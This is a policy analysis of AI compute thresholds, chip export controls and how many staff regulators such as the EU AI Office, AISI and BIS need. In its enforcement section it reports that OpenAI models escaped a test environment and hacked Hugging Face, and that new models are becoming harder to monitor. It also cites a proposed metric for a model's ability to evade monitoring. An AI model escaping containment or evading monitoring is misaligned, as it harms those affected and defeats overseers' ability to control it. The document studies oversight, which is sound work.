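Openly released weights are often the quickest way around a control. The best open models come from Chinese developers, who are six to nine months behind, according to estimates that US senators cited. If that gap holds and Chinese companies keep publishing their weights, anyone can download a model with a new capability less than a year after the capability first appears in a closed model.

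Running a downloaded model takes little hardware. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B fits on two servers with eight H100s each, well below the equivalent of 760 H100s at which BIS's November rule begins. The two servers together cost about $32 an hour at $2 per chip-hour. A threshold can therefore protect against a capability for longer than six to nine months only if developers above the threshold choose, or are required, to keep that capability out of the models they release.

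### Cheaper chips

FLOP thresholds count operations, so falling chip prices do not change which runs they cover, but lower prices do let more people afford a run of a given size. At the prices given earlier, an H100's worth of computing power costs $25,000 when bought as an H100 and about $15,000 when bought as part of a B200. That 40% fall, between chips released roughly two years apart, is a little slower than the 1.4-fold yearly gain in computing power per dollar that many forecasts use.

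Cheaper chips multiply the effect of better methods. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% of peak speed, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If methods improve sixfold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, the cost of the same capability falls 8.4-fold a year, to about $17 million after one year and $240,000 after three. A small company or a criminal group could afford the latter. A chip shortage could keep rental prices high and slow the fall in cost considerably.

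### Chips made in China

Export controls also weaken as the target country learns to make its own chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to produce about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, equivalent to about 460,000 H100s. Epoch AI expected the world to add between 20 and 40 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so Huawei's planned output of this chip would be about 1% to 2% of the total. If that output doubled every year, it would take more than five years to reach 20 million H100-equivalents a year.

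But a single training run needs only a small share of this output. Performing 10^26 FLOP in three months would take about 42,000 of these chips, or 7% of what Huawei planned to make in 2026. The controls can still limit how many experiments Chinese developers run and how many customers they serve, but regulators can no longer expect them to keep a determined Chinese company from training a model of the size Anthropic mostly trains.

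### Whether a control still buys time

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, argues that a compute control can still be useful even if every capability becomes cheap within a few years. Better efficiency has two effects. The access effect lets more people reach a given capability. The performance effect lets everyone get more from the compute they already have, so the largest developers can use the same improvement to build something better still. They therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, which gives society some time to prepare before others catch up.

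This argument assumes that the leaders keep investing more than others, that they can use the new methods too, and that extra capability stays worth having. It also matters whether a better model helps with defence. A company with the best model can find and fix software flaws before attackers with weaker models discover them, but a stronger model is less help against a pathogen if hospitals have no vaccine.

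Figures from Ho and colleagues give a rough estimate of how long a control delays a rival. Frontier capability has risen by about 0.55 units a year. A developer with a tenth of the compute is 0.168 × ln(10) ≈ 0.39 units less capable, which the frontier gains in about eight months. So a control that cuts a rival's compute by 90% puts the rival about eight months behind, provided that its compute keeps growing as fast as the leader's and its methods are as good. If the rival's compute stops growing, it can improve only through better methods and needs about 15 months to reach today's frontier.

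The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. By the same calculation, this should give it a lead of about seven months, which fits the senators' six to nine. The match may be partly luck, since k is so uncertain and Chinese developers can rent chips abroad and copy American models. Even without the controls, American companies would have had more compute than Chinese ones, so the controls account for only part of the seven months.

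### The case that small developers catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage will eventually shrink. They compare a leading developer with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on training. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. The leader also increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year. Loss depends on effective compute, C, as follows:

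loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, because some of the next words in a text cannot be predicted. As both developers approach that floor, extra compute helps the leader less and less. By the formula, the leader's advantage in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it is below 0.09, although the leader is by then spending about 340,000 times as much as its rival. With the newer estimate of a sixfold gain in methods, the peak comes after about two and a half years.

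Gundlach and colleagues call the period when large developers are far ahead a "governance window", in which regulators can focus on a few companies. They conclude that restricting total compute may not stop frontier capabilities from becoming ubiquitous afterwards.

The result depends on the assumptions that models learn from a fixed body of human text and that smaller differences in loss mean smaller differences in ability. The researchers doubt that either holds for reinforcement learning, where a model can go beyond imitating people. They also recognise that in a contest, such as between an attacker and a defender, a small advantage may decide the outcome.

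Their own evidence was mixed. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use, the best had come much closer to the overall leader. But when they compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap was constant or growing.

Evidence from 2026 also fits their model poorly. Diminishing returns should make loss fall more slowly, but METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates that OpenAI's has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, capability gains did not speed up as much, and researchers disagree about why. This suggests that loss is a poor guide to how far ahead a leader is in ability.

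There is also no clear sign that the leading developers are nearing a limit. Anthropic's strongest unreleased model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index in November, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. But open models lag only briefly, which supports the prediction that others will catch up with any given capability. Anthropic's small training runs support that prediction less than they appear to, because Anthropic is among the world's largest users of compute.

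The two papers largely agree that any given capability will become cheap to reach. They disagree about whether the leaders will still be far enough ahead to help with defence when it does. For the next few years the evidence favours Pilz, Heim and Brown, but a government should not count on the lead to protect it from a danger that has no good defence.

### When to change the number

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch a particular dangerous capability has to fall about sixfold a year, while one meant to pick out the largest training runs has to rise with them, by about 4.3-fold a year. After one year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would move to 1.7 × 10^25 for the first purpose and to 4.3 × 10^26 for the second. Legislators should therefore write the purpose into the law, so that whoever revises the threshold knows whether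 to raise or lower it.

California's legislators worried mostly that the law would cover too many companies. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains the annual review as a response to the risk that more and more models would cross a fixed threshold. Anthropic's figures point to the opposite problem, that the law would cover too few companies, but they came out six months after the deadline for public comments on the review. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page gives that deadline as June 1, 2026.

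A regulator should lower the compute threshold when tests find the dangerous capability in models below it. The usual objection is cost. David Sacks argues that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would burden small developers, while rich laboratories could absorb the expense. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* adds that leading models use about 100 times that much compute. Most of the 2026 Claude models, however, exceed 10^25 by a factor of ten at most. Applying the expensive duties only to developers above a set revenue would answer much of the cost objection.

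If the review is yearly and the legislature takes another year to act on it, the compute needed for the capability could fall 36-fold before the threshold changes. The legislature could instead approve a schedule of threshold reductions in advance, perhaps at the cautious rate of 2.8-fold a year. Even a good schedule eventually stops working. At sixfold a year, a threshold that starts at 10^26 falls to 10^24 in about 31 months, and by then it covers runs that many ordinary companies can afford and inspectors can barely detect.

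**Raising the threshold** makes sense when tests have repeatedly found nothing dangerous in the models just above it, or when society has learned to cope with what those models can do. A threshold meant to catch frontier models should stay below the one trained with the least compute, however large the biggest runs become. To identify that model, the regulator needs confidential compute figures from developers, since outside estimates are too rough. Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP because of the size of GPT-6 Astra would leave some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 below it, even though the EU's law aims at the most advanced models.

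**Adding capability tests.** Once models with similar compute differ widely in capability, no single number will sort them well. Kaplan proposes tracking a general capability score, the model's ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models. Kaplan also points out that a developer could make its pretraining loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, because customers don't pay for low loss. To get a lower capability score, it would have to sell a worse product or cheat on the test, and evaluators have a fair chance of catching cheating.

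**Letting a restriction lapse.** Restricting a capability does little good once anyone can download a model that has it. The regulator should then move its staff to defences and to the next capability, though it may want to keep a cheap reporting requirement. Restrictions are easier to end if they have an expiry date from the start. The legislature can base that date on when the earliest way around the restriction is expected to open, and renew the restriction only if new evidence shows that this route is still closed.

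Suppose a government wants two years to repair the software in its hospitals before criminals have a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra. A group with $10 million to spend on chip time could perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP today. With methods and hardware together improving 8.4-fold a year, it would be a little over two years before the group could train such a model itself, which gives the government just enough time. But if an open model of that quality appears in nine months, the group can download it. In that case, the government has to persuade or require developers to hold back the relevant abilities, or finish the most important repairs within nine months.

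## Estimating the staff that oversight needs

A regulator can estimate its staff from three figures for each duty: the number of cases a year, the number of people each case takes, and how long they spend on it. Few governments publish such an estimate for AI. The European Commission came close in November 2025, when it proposed that the AI Office supervise many AI systems as well as models. Its financial statement, which the Council of the EU has published, lists 53 posts for the new tasks, such as examining training data and source code, handling complaints, dealing with serious incidents and imposing penalties. But the statement does not give the expected number of complaints, incidents or penalties, and its table of expected outputs is blank, so readers cannot check whether 53 posts is the right number.

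### The work and the skills

Regulating compute and the models trained with it involves at least eight kinds of work. No single body does all of them.

| Duty | What staff do | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing notifications | Recalculate the training compute and compare the developer's safety report with its test results | Machine-learning engineers, lawyers |
| Testing models | Build tests, run them and judge the results | Machine-learning engineers, specialists in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry |
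| Investigating incidents | Read logs, question the developer and find the cause | Security engineers, investigators |
| Processing licences | Classify chips, find out who owns the buyer and set conditions | Chip engineers, country analysts, people who read Chinese company records |
| Inspecting sites | Count chips, compare serial numbers and read power and network meters | Data-centre engineers, inspectors who speak the local language |
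| Tracing shipments | Follow invoices, customs records and payments from seller to user | Criminal investigators, customs and financial analysts |
| Drafting rules | Turn a technical limit into legal text and answer public comments | Lawyers, engineers, economists |
| Litigating | Prepare evidence and defend decisions in court | Trial lawyers, expert witnesses |

Most of these duties need people from more than one profession. An engineer can see that a developer's chips could have performed twice the FLOP it declared, but a lawyer is needed to establish what proof the regulator may demand. Staff can move between some jobs but not others. A security engineer who tests models can help investigate a hacking incident, but a biologist who tests whether a model helps with pathogens will be of little use in tracing chips through a shell company.

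### Testing alone

The following numbers are an illustration of the method, not measurements. Suppose that eight developers each release four models a year, and that six people spend four weeks testing each model:

8 developers × 4 releases × 6 people × 4 weeks = 768 staff-weeks

After holidays, illness and training, a full-time employee works about 45 weeks a year:

768 ÷ 45 ≈ 17 full-time posts

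The regulator has no control over the release rate, and the answer rises in proportion to it.

| Releases per developer per year | Models to test | Staff-weeks | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 384 | 9 |
| 4 | 32 | 768 | 17 |
| 8 | 64 | 1,536 | 34 |
| 12 | 96 | 2,304 | 51 |

The number of developers has the same effect. In mid-2025, Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP included models from 12 developers. Overseeing them would require 26 posts if each developer made four releases.

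The regulator can reduce the work by fully testing only some releases. With monthly releases, it might fully test half of the models and give the rest, which are minor updates, a one-week check by two people. That would take 28 posts instead of 51. But an update classed as minor may turn out to have a dangerous new ability, and the regulator has only the developer's description to go by when it chooses which models to test fully.

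Seventeen posts are also too few because they leave no slack. With 32 releases a year and four weeks of testing each, about 2.5 tests are in progress at any time, which is as many as 17 people can staff. A team that size falls behind when two developers release models in the same week, and has no spare capacity to catch up. If releases come at random, five or more tests will overlap about a tenth of the time. A regulator that wanted enough people for four tests at once, and accepted a queue when there were more, would need about 28 posts. The alternative is to shorten the tests when releases bunch together, which is likely when competing developers rush to match each other.

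### A whole regulator

The next table extends the illustration to all eight duties. The volumes and times are again invented, so anyone designing a regulator would need to replace them with their own figures.

| Duty | Cases a year | People × weeks per case | Staff-weeks | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing notifications | 32 | 2 × 2 | 128 | 3 |
| Testing models | 32 | 6 × 4 | 768 | 17 |
| Investigating incidents | 24 | 3 × 3 | 216 | 5 |
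| Drafting rules | 4 | 3 × 15 | 180 | 4 |
| Litigating | 3 | 4 × 30 | 360 | 8 |
| Processing licences | 2,000 | 1 × 0.4 | 800 | 18 |
| Inspecting sites | 100 | 3 × 1.5 | 450 | 10 |
| Tracing shipments | 30 | 2 × 12 | 720 | 16 |
| **Total** | | | **3,622** | **about 80** |

Managers, computer support, security and administration might add a quarter to the 80 posts, bringing the total to about 100. Of the 80, the first five duties, which concern models and rules, take 37, and the three that concern chips take 44 (the sum is off by one because of rounding). If developers released a model every month, the first five duties would need 77 posts.

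Staffing for site inspection depends most on where the law sets its threshold. The 20 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025 would fill at most 2,000 sites of 10,000 each. Visiting each site once a year would take 200 posts at the rate in the table. If a treaty lowered the threshold to 1,000 H100-equivalents, there could be up to 20,000 sites, and inspecting them would take 2,000 posts. The true numbers would be smaller because much of the world's compute is in a few very large data centres, but a tenfold cut in the threshold can still multiply the inspectors' work several times.

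The number of weeks each case takes is the least reliable figure in any such estimate, because hardly anyone has done this work before. A new regulator could have its staff record their hours by duty from the first day and redo the estimate after a year.

### What the four bodies have

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives staff figures for Britain's AISI and the EU AI Office. AISI said in August 2025 that it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical staff. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave the AI Office figure in a parliamentary answer, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The BIS figures cover all the goods it controls, from machine tools to chemicals.

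| Body | Main duties | Staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (EU) | Enforce the rules for general-purpose models, supervise some AI systems and promote AI in Europe | More than 140 (2026) | €46.5 million in initial funding |
| AISI (UK) | Test frontier models and research their risks, with no regulatory powers | About 250, including 90 technical (August 2025) | £100 million in initial funding (2023) |
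| CAISSI (US) | Test models for national-security risks under voluntary agreements | No official count | $10 million a year |
| BIS (US) | License exports, inspect buyers abroad and investigate violations | Between 500 and 600, including roughly 150 agents and a dozen officers abroad (2024) | About $190 million (2025), $235 million (2026) |

The two European sums are not yearly budgets, but a yearly staff cost can be roughly estimated from the Commission's financial statement. It puts the staff cost of its 53 posts at about €5.8 million in 2027, or €109,000 per post. At that rate, 140 people would cost about €15 million a year, not including computing or outside experts.

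CAISI's $10 million would pay for about 40 people at $250,000 each, including overheads, if it spent nothing on computing. That is enough for the 17 testers in the illustration but not for the 51 that monthly releases would require. AISI is much better placed because it has 90 technical staff, has no notifications to review or fines to defend in court, and can choose which models to test. The AI Office has fewer people than AISI and, by Transformer's count, well over 100 responsibilities.

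### Counting the AI Office

Published staff figures for the AI Office range from 36 to more than 140, and calls for more staff range from 100 to over 200. Most of the disagreement arises because the figures include different groups of people.

The 140 staff are everyone in the office. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units, four of which work on robotics, innovation, health and "societal good". The staff who deal with the AI Act are mainly in the other two, "Regulation and Compliance" and "AI Safety".

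The AI Safety unit oversees the most advanced models. Virkkunen said it had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) counted 36 in late July. The New York Times reported about 40 in September, according to Uuk (2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Different dates or a few vacant posts could explain these small differences.

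The 38 new people will do new work, so they will not relieve the staff who examine frontier models. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press report, described them as an expansion of the office that would monitor companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. The number matches the Commission's financial statement, which divides the 53 posts into 38 new and 15 redeployed. Those posts are for supervising AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, when the same company makes the product and the model behind it. They also cover AI built into very large online platforms. The 15 redeployed staff may leave gaps, because the Commission wrote that existing staff were already fully occupied with the AI Act.

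| Who wants more staff | Number | Who would be included |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs who drafted the EU's code of practice | 100 | AI Safety unit |
| The same chairs | 200 | Everyone implementing the AI Act |
| Pour Demain, a think tank | At least 160 by 2030 | Staff supervising general-purpose models |
| Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament | Over 200 by the end of 2025 | Regulation and Compliance unit plus AI Safety unit |

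The chairs' request appears on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and they took its numbers from an earlier group of AI experts. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports the Pour Demain figure of 160. That figure is different from the 160 people the whole office would have had in 2025 if it had added 35 to its 125 as planned.

*Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) based its figure of 200 staff on comparisons with other bodies rather than a count of tasks. At the time, the office had about 85 staff, about 30 of them working on the AI Act, while Britain's institute had over 150 and no law to implement. The Commission had also promised 200 people to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

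The AI Safety unit has about 40 people, and the comparable figure the chairs want is 100. Pour Demain's 160 is harder to compare with current staffing, because some lawyers in the Regulation and Compliance unit also work on general-purpose models. In the illustration, the five duties that concern models and rules require 37 posts at four releases a year and 77 at twelve, excluding managers and support staff. The present unit could therefore only just handle four releases a year. The calls for 100 or more look reasonable if developers release models monthly, or if the office wants to test models thoroughly and still have people free for an emergency.

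### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The AI Office received its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. A developer that ignores a demand for information faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the other rules for general-purpose models.

On August 24 the office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their extra duties. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, found the requests less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts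 enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts.

In November the Commission went back to OpenAI and Anthropic with questions about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

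A small team can send questions to every developer in Europe, but checking the answers takes far more people. Three campaign groups made this point in an open letter to EU leaders. They wrote that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results. They want the office to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines.

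Four months is a short time to judge a regulator. The Commission opened its first formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act within months of starting to enforce it, but imposed no fines in the first year. Christoph points out that the Commission's team for that law was larger and had long experience with competition cases.

Staff shortages also explain only some of the AI Office's difficulties. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The New York Times reported that staff and budget limits had hampered enforcement, but also that the incident fell into a legal grey area because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Another hundred engineers would not remove that legal uncertainty or settle whether to step up regulation. According to the same report, the Commission's leaders had yet to decide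 whether to do so because it could be economically and geopolitically damaging if other countries did not follow.

### Queues and missing inspectors at BIS

BIS is larger than the other bodies and has a much older system of licences and inspections, so its record shows more clearly what happens when the work outgrows the staff.

One result is delay. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of licence applications were waiting, and quoted an official who called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. The Commerce Department replied that BIS no longer rubber-stamped applications that raised serious security concerns. Both could be true, since careful reviews take longer. But BIS's leaders also influence which applications it handles first, and they reportedly pressed staff to hurry the H200 approvals for China.

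BIS will probably have more applications to process because its November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, whoever the customer is. If the rule produced 2,000 applications a year and each took two working days, BIS would need 18 more licensing officers, as in the illustration. Without them, applicants would wait longer or officers would spend less time on each review.

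Checks abroad are even more limited. BIS relies on about a dozen export control officers at embassies and consulates to visit foreign buyers. In early 2025 one of them, posted in Singapore, covered Southeast Asia and Australia. That region includes four of the five countries in the new rule (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand). If a check takes a week, including travel and a report, that officer can carry out about 45 a year across all kinds of controlled goods. BIS can send agents from the United States for an important case, as it did for Megaspeed, but not routinely.

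BIS's funding has also been unpredictable. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million that Congress had set aside for the agency. This was 10.5% of its budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. At $200,000 each, that would pay for about 100 people. Senators of both parties objected, and Democrats called the decision illegal. Congress gave BIS more money for 2026, but hiring and training investigators takes time.

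### Investigations that stalled

Former Commerce Department officials have described a problem that more staff would not solve. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (November 2026) reported their allegations that the department, under Secretary Howard Lutnick, had failed to act on evidence of smuggling, as well as their complaints of chaos and micromanagement.

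A second report followed on December 3. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes its main findings that dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025, and that investigators grew so frustrated by interference from Lutnick and others that they began passing cases to the FBI. "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official said. Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on December 17, according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026).

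The department says it handled the Megaspeed inquiry properly, and it can cite the 17 people prosecutors have accused of smuggling chips. Those prosecutions do not contradict the former officials, because a case that investigators handed to the FBI could still lead to an indictment, which the government would count as a success.

The accounts come from people who have left and may have grievances, so the hearing and any documents that Congress obtains will be important. If the accounts are right, each new investigator would add less than the staffing estimate assumes, because the agency's leaders can quietly stop a case. Congress could check for this by asking how many cases the agency opens, closes and passes to other agencies each year, and why.

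*Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) examines Commerce's shift from guidance to penalties. The shift saves staff time in the short run but may require more later, because companies that get no guidance make more honest mistakes, which investigators then have to distinguish from smuggling.

### How other regulators compare

Regulators in older industries have far more staff per company or plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about 2,800 staff in 2024 and oversaw 94 power reactors, or roughly 30 per reactor, although some of the staff dealt with fuel plants and medical uses of radioactive material. It usually stations two inspectors permanently at each plant, so they know the site and its staff before anything goes wrong.

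Bank supervisors also work inside the largest firms. In 2012 the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase alone, more than the AI Office now has for all the world's frontier developers combined. Even so, the bank lost over $6 billion that year on trades by its London office. The examiners had missed warning signs, and a Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld information from them.

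The team for the Digital Services Act is a closer match to the AI Office because it enforces a new technology law from the same building. With its promised staff of 200, it would have eight people for each of the roughly 25 very large platforms and search engines it supervises. The AI Safety unit has about three people for each of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list. Pour Demain's figure of 160 staff would raise that to 13.

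These ratios are only a rough guide. A reactor design stays the same for decades, so an inspector's knowledge of it stays useful, while a frontier model may be obsolete within a year. This suggests that AI regulators need more people per company than the size of their industry implies. But one team can write a test that runs on every developer's models, whereas each nuclear plant needs its own inspectors.

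### Replacing staff with AI tools

AI tools can do part of the work in most of the eight duties. They can run tests overnight, summarise thousands of pages of logs, compare a safety report with last year's, and search company registries in several languages for the owner of a chip buyer. How much staff time they save depends on how much of each job people still have to do.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that 60% of the work on a model test consists of preparing and running it, and that AI tools make this part five times faster. The other 40% is deciding what the results mean, discussing them with the developer and writing a report that will stand up in court. Each test then takes:

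24 staff-weeks × (0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 5) ≈ 12.5 staff-weeks

The 32 tests a year would then need 9 posts instead of 17. But if developers use the same tools to release models every month, 96 tests would need 27 posts, more than the 17 needed without the tools. Even if the first part took no time, the 32 tests would still need 7 posts.

Some duties will benefit less. Someone has to enter a data centre and open the racks, at least until chips can report their own location reliably. A fined company can ask a court to examine how the regulator reached its decision, so an official has to understand the evidence well enough to defend the decision.

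AI tools also create a conflict of interest, because the best models belong to the companies under investigation. A regulator would find it hard to justify putting one developer's secrets into another developer's service. It could instead run an openly available model on its own machines, but the best open models are some months behind, and the regulator would need engineers to maintain the system.

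### Using outside auditors

A regulator can also have outside firms do the testing. The AI Office may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and the Commission's 2025 proposal would let it assign some assessments of AI systems to private certification bodies. British financial regulators can order a bank to pay for a report by an outside specialist, and can choose the specialist themselves.

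In the illustration, auditors might test all 32 models. The regulator would assign one person for two weeks to review each report and would repeat four of the tests itself to check that the auditors had done them properly. This would take the regulator 160 staff-weeks, or about 4 posts instead of 17. But the auditors would still need 17 people, so the total demand for experts would rise to about 21. Christoph says that there are even fewer qualified independent evaluators than staff in the AI Office's own unit, so an audit system might take the people the regulator hoped to hire.

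Aviation shows how badly delegation can go wrong. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let about 1,500 Boeing employees certify parts of their own company's aircraft on its behalf. The FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50 staff. A congressional investigation found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the flight-control software from the FAA. Independent auditors would have less reason to hide such information than a company's own employees, but they too depend on AI developers for access and future work.

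A regulator needs enough specialists of its own to repeat auditors' tests and recognise flawed ones. Four posts could not cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and loss of control in any depth. The regulator needs at least eight specialists, two in each field so that the field is still covered if one is ill or leaves, however much of the routine testing the auditors do.

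## Recruiting technical staff and keeping them independent

A regulator that wants to hire even eight specialists has to compete with AI companies for them. Transformer reported that in autumn 2025 the AI Office still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December.

### Why posts stay empty

Pay is the most obvious reason. The table converts pounds at $1.35.

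| Employer | Post | Yearly pay | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Posts advertised in 2025 | | $55,000–120,000 |
| AISI | Technical staff, level 4 | £85,000–95,000 | $115,000–128,000 |
| AISI | Technical staff, levels 6 and 7 | £125,000–145,000 | $169,000–196,000 |
| CAISSI | Research scientist (December 2025) | | $120,579–195,200 |
| Leading AI companies | Median software engineer | | Over $500,000 |

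AISI's figures come from its job advertisements, including *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, listed on IT Jobs Watch. CAISI's come from *Apply on USAJobs*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses the centre. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) takes the company figure from Levels.fyi, where employees report their pay. Well-known researchers earn far more, and Meta reportedly offered packages worth up to $1.5 billion. Public employers do offer some extras. EU staff pay little tax, and AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary to a pension, or about £20,000 a year at the top level.

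Suppose CAISSI wanted to pay the 17 testers in the earlier illustration the company median instead of its own maximum:

17 × ($500,000 − $195,200) ≈ $5.2 million a year

That is more than half of the centre's $10 million appropriation, and it would still not attract the people whom companies value most.

But some public bodies recruit much better than others that pay about the same. AISI's top pay level is almost exactly the same as CAISI's, yet AISI has more than three times as many staff. AISI's larger budget explains some of the difference, as does weaker competition from London's AI companies, which generally pay less than San Francisco's. The rest probably comes from how each body hires and whom it is allowed to hire.

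Hiring at the AI Office takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, says candidates take other jobs while they wait. The American process is also off-putting. In a CAISI vacancy notice for a job evaluating AI, NIST tells applicants that it will read only the first two pages of a CV. Successful candidates must disclose their finances every year and take a drug test. They may also have to serve a trial year, after which they lose the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them is in the public interest. The application form includes four optional essay questions, and applicants must certify that they did not use AI to answer them.

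Nationality rules shrink the pool further. The Commission employs only EU citizens and is under political pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, says that there are very few European AI experts and that many of them move to the United States for higher pay. CAISI requires US citizenship. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas, but the usual security clearance requires two or more years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. A newly arrived researcher may therefore be unable to work on the most sensitive threats.

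Location also affects recruitment. European specialists who stay in Europe tend to prefer London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels. AISI expects staff in its London office three days a week. CAISI lets some recruits work in San Francisco, so they can leave an AI company without moving house.

Agencies that use short contracts have to recruit constantly. NIST can extend the advertised CAISI post for up to four years. If a newcomer needs six months to become useful, they spend a quarter of a two-year term learning, but only an eighth of a four-year term. A team of 17 on two-year terms would also have to replace eight or nine people every year.

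### What governments have tried

AISI adds a "technical talent allowance" to the normal civil service salary. At level 4, the base salary is £42,495 and the allowance is £42,505 to £52,505, which at least doubles the pay. An average allowance of £60,000 would cost about £5.4 million a year for 90 technical staff. The main risk is resentment among colleagues on the same grade who don't get the allowance.

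AISI has used this freedom to recruit senior people, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. It may pay a research director more than £145,000, and in 2024 it took the problem of hiring sought-after staff to Britain's recruitment regulator, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, also credits its recruiting success to a deliberate effort to free it from normal bureaucracy. Nobody has separated the effect of pay from that of reduced bureaucracy. At least two of AISI's recruits in 2025 came from the EU's AI Office.

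US agencies have less room to raise pay. The normal pay scale stops at $195,200. A 25% bonus would bring that to $244,000, and salary, bonuses and awards together normally cannot exceed $250,600, which is half the company median. The federal personnel office can exempt a few "critical" posts from this ceiling. Mahmood proposes letting each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the usual pay and hiring rules, as the Pentagon can already do for some specialists.

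**Direct hiring.** The personnel office is letting agencies skip most hiring procedures for technical AI jobs until 2028, so NIST does not have to rank applicants or give preference to military veterans. This authority costs almost nothing and saves time, but it removes rules that Congress wrote to prevent favouritism. Mahmood says it helps agencies select candidates but not attract them. GAO, the US federal auditor, has recommended that NIST track how often it uses such flexibilities. Without those records, NIST cannot tell which ones work.

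**Contract agents.** The AI Office recruited 27 technology specialists as contract agents in two rounds in 2024. EU institutions employ contract agents for fixed terms outside the permanent civil service, and the Commission can hire them without the long competitions it runs for permanent posts. But EU rules limit these contracts to six years in total, and the pay scales are rigid. An investigation that begins in a specialist's fifth year could easily outlast the contract.

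**Fellowships and secondments.** The US Tech Force places groups of 1,000 fellows in federal agencies, which pay them, for one or two years. It drew over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, which suggests that many technologists would work for the government temporarily. Mahmood estimates that Congress could cover a third of the fellows' salaries for $50 million, which implies an average salary of about $150,000. Fellows bring recent knowledge, but agencies lose most of it when they leave.

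Agencies can also borrow staff from universities and nonprofits and share the cost with them. CAISI has sought guest researchers, according to Executive Gov. Mahmood proposes a reserve of experts who would work for the government up to 130 days a year while keeping their company jobs. This would suit a tax agency that wanted help with software, but at a body that tests frontier models, a developer's employee could examine competitors' secrets.

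**Panels and outside evaluators.** The 60 experts on the AI Office's scientific panel can formally alert the office to a dangerous model. The AI Act requires them to be independent of developers and to publicly declare their interests. They work part-time, so they can challenge the office's reasoning but cannot replace a team that spends four weeks testing a model.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, budgets outside contracts at CAISSI at 10% of staff and overhead costs. It puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so contracts make sense for rare skills the centre needs for a few weeks. The government should at least require contractors to disclose any income from the developers they test.

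### Former employers and shareholdings

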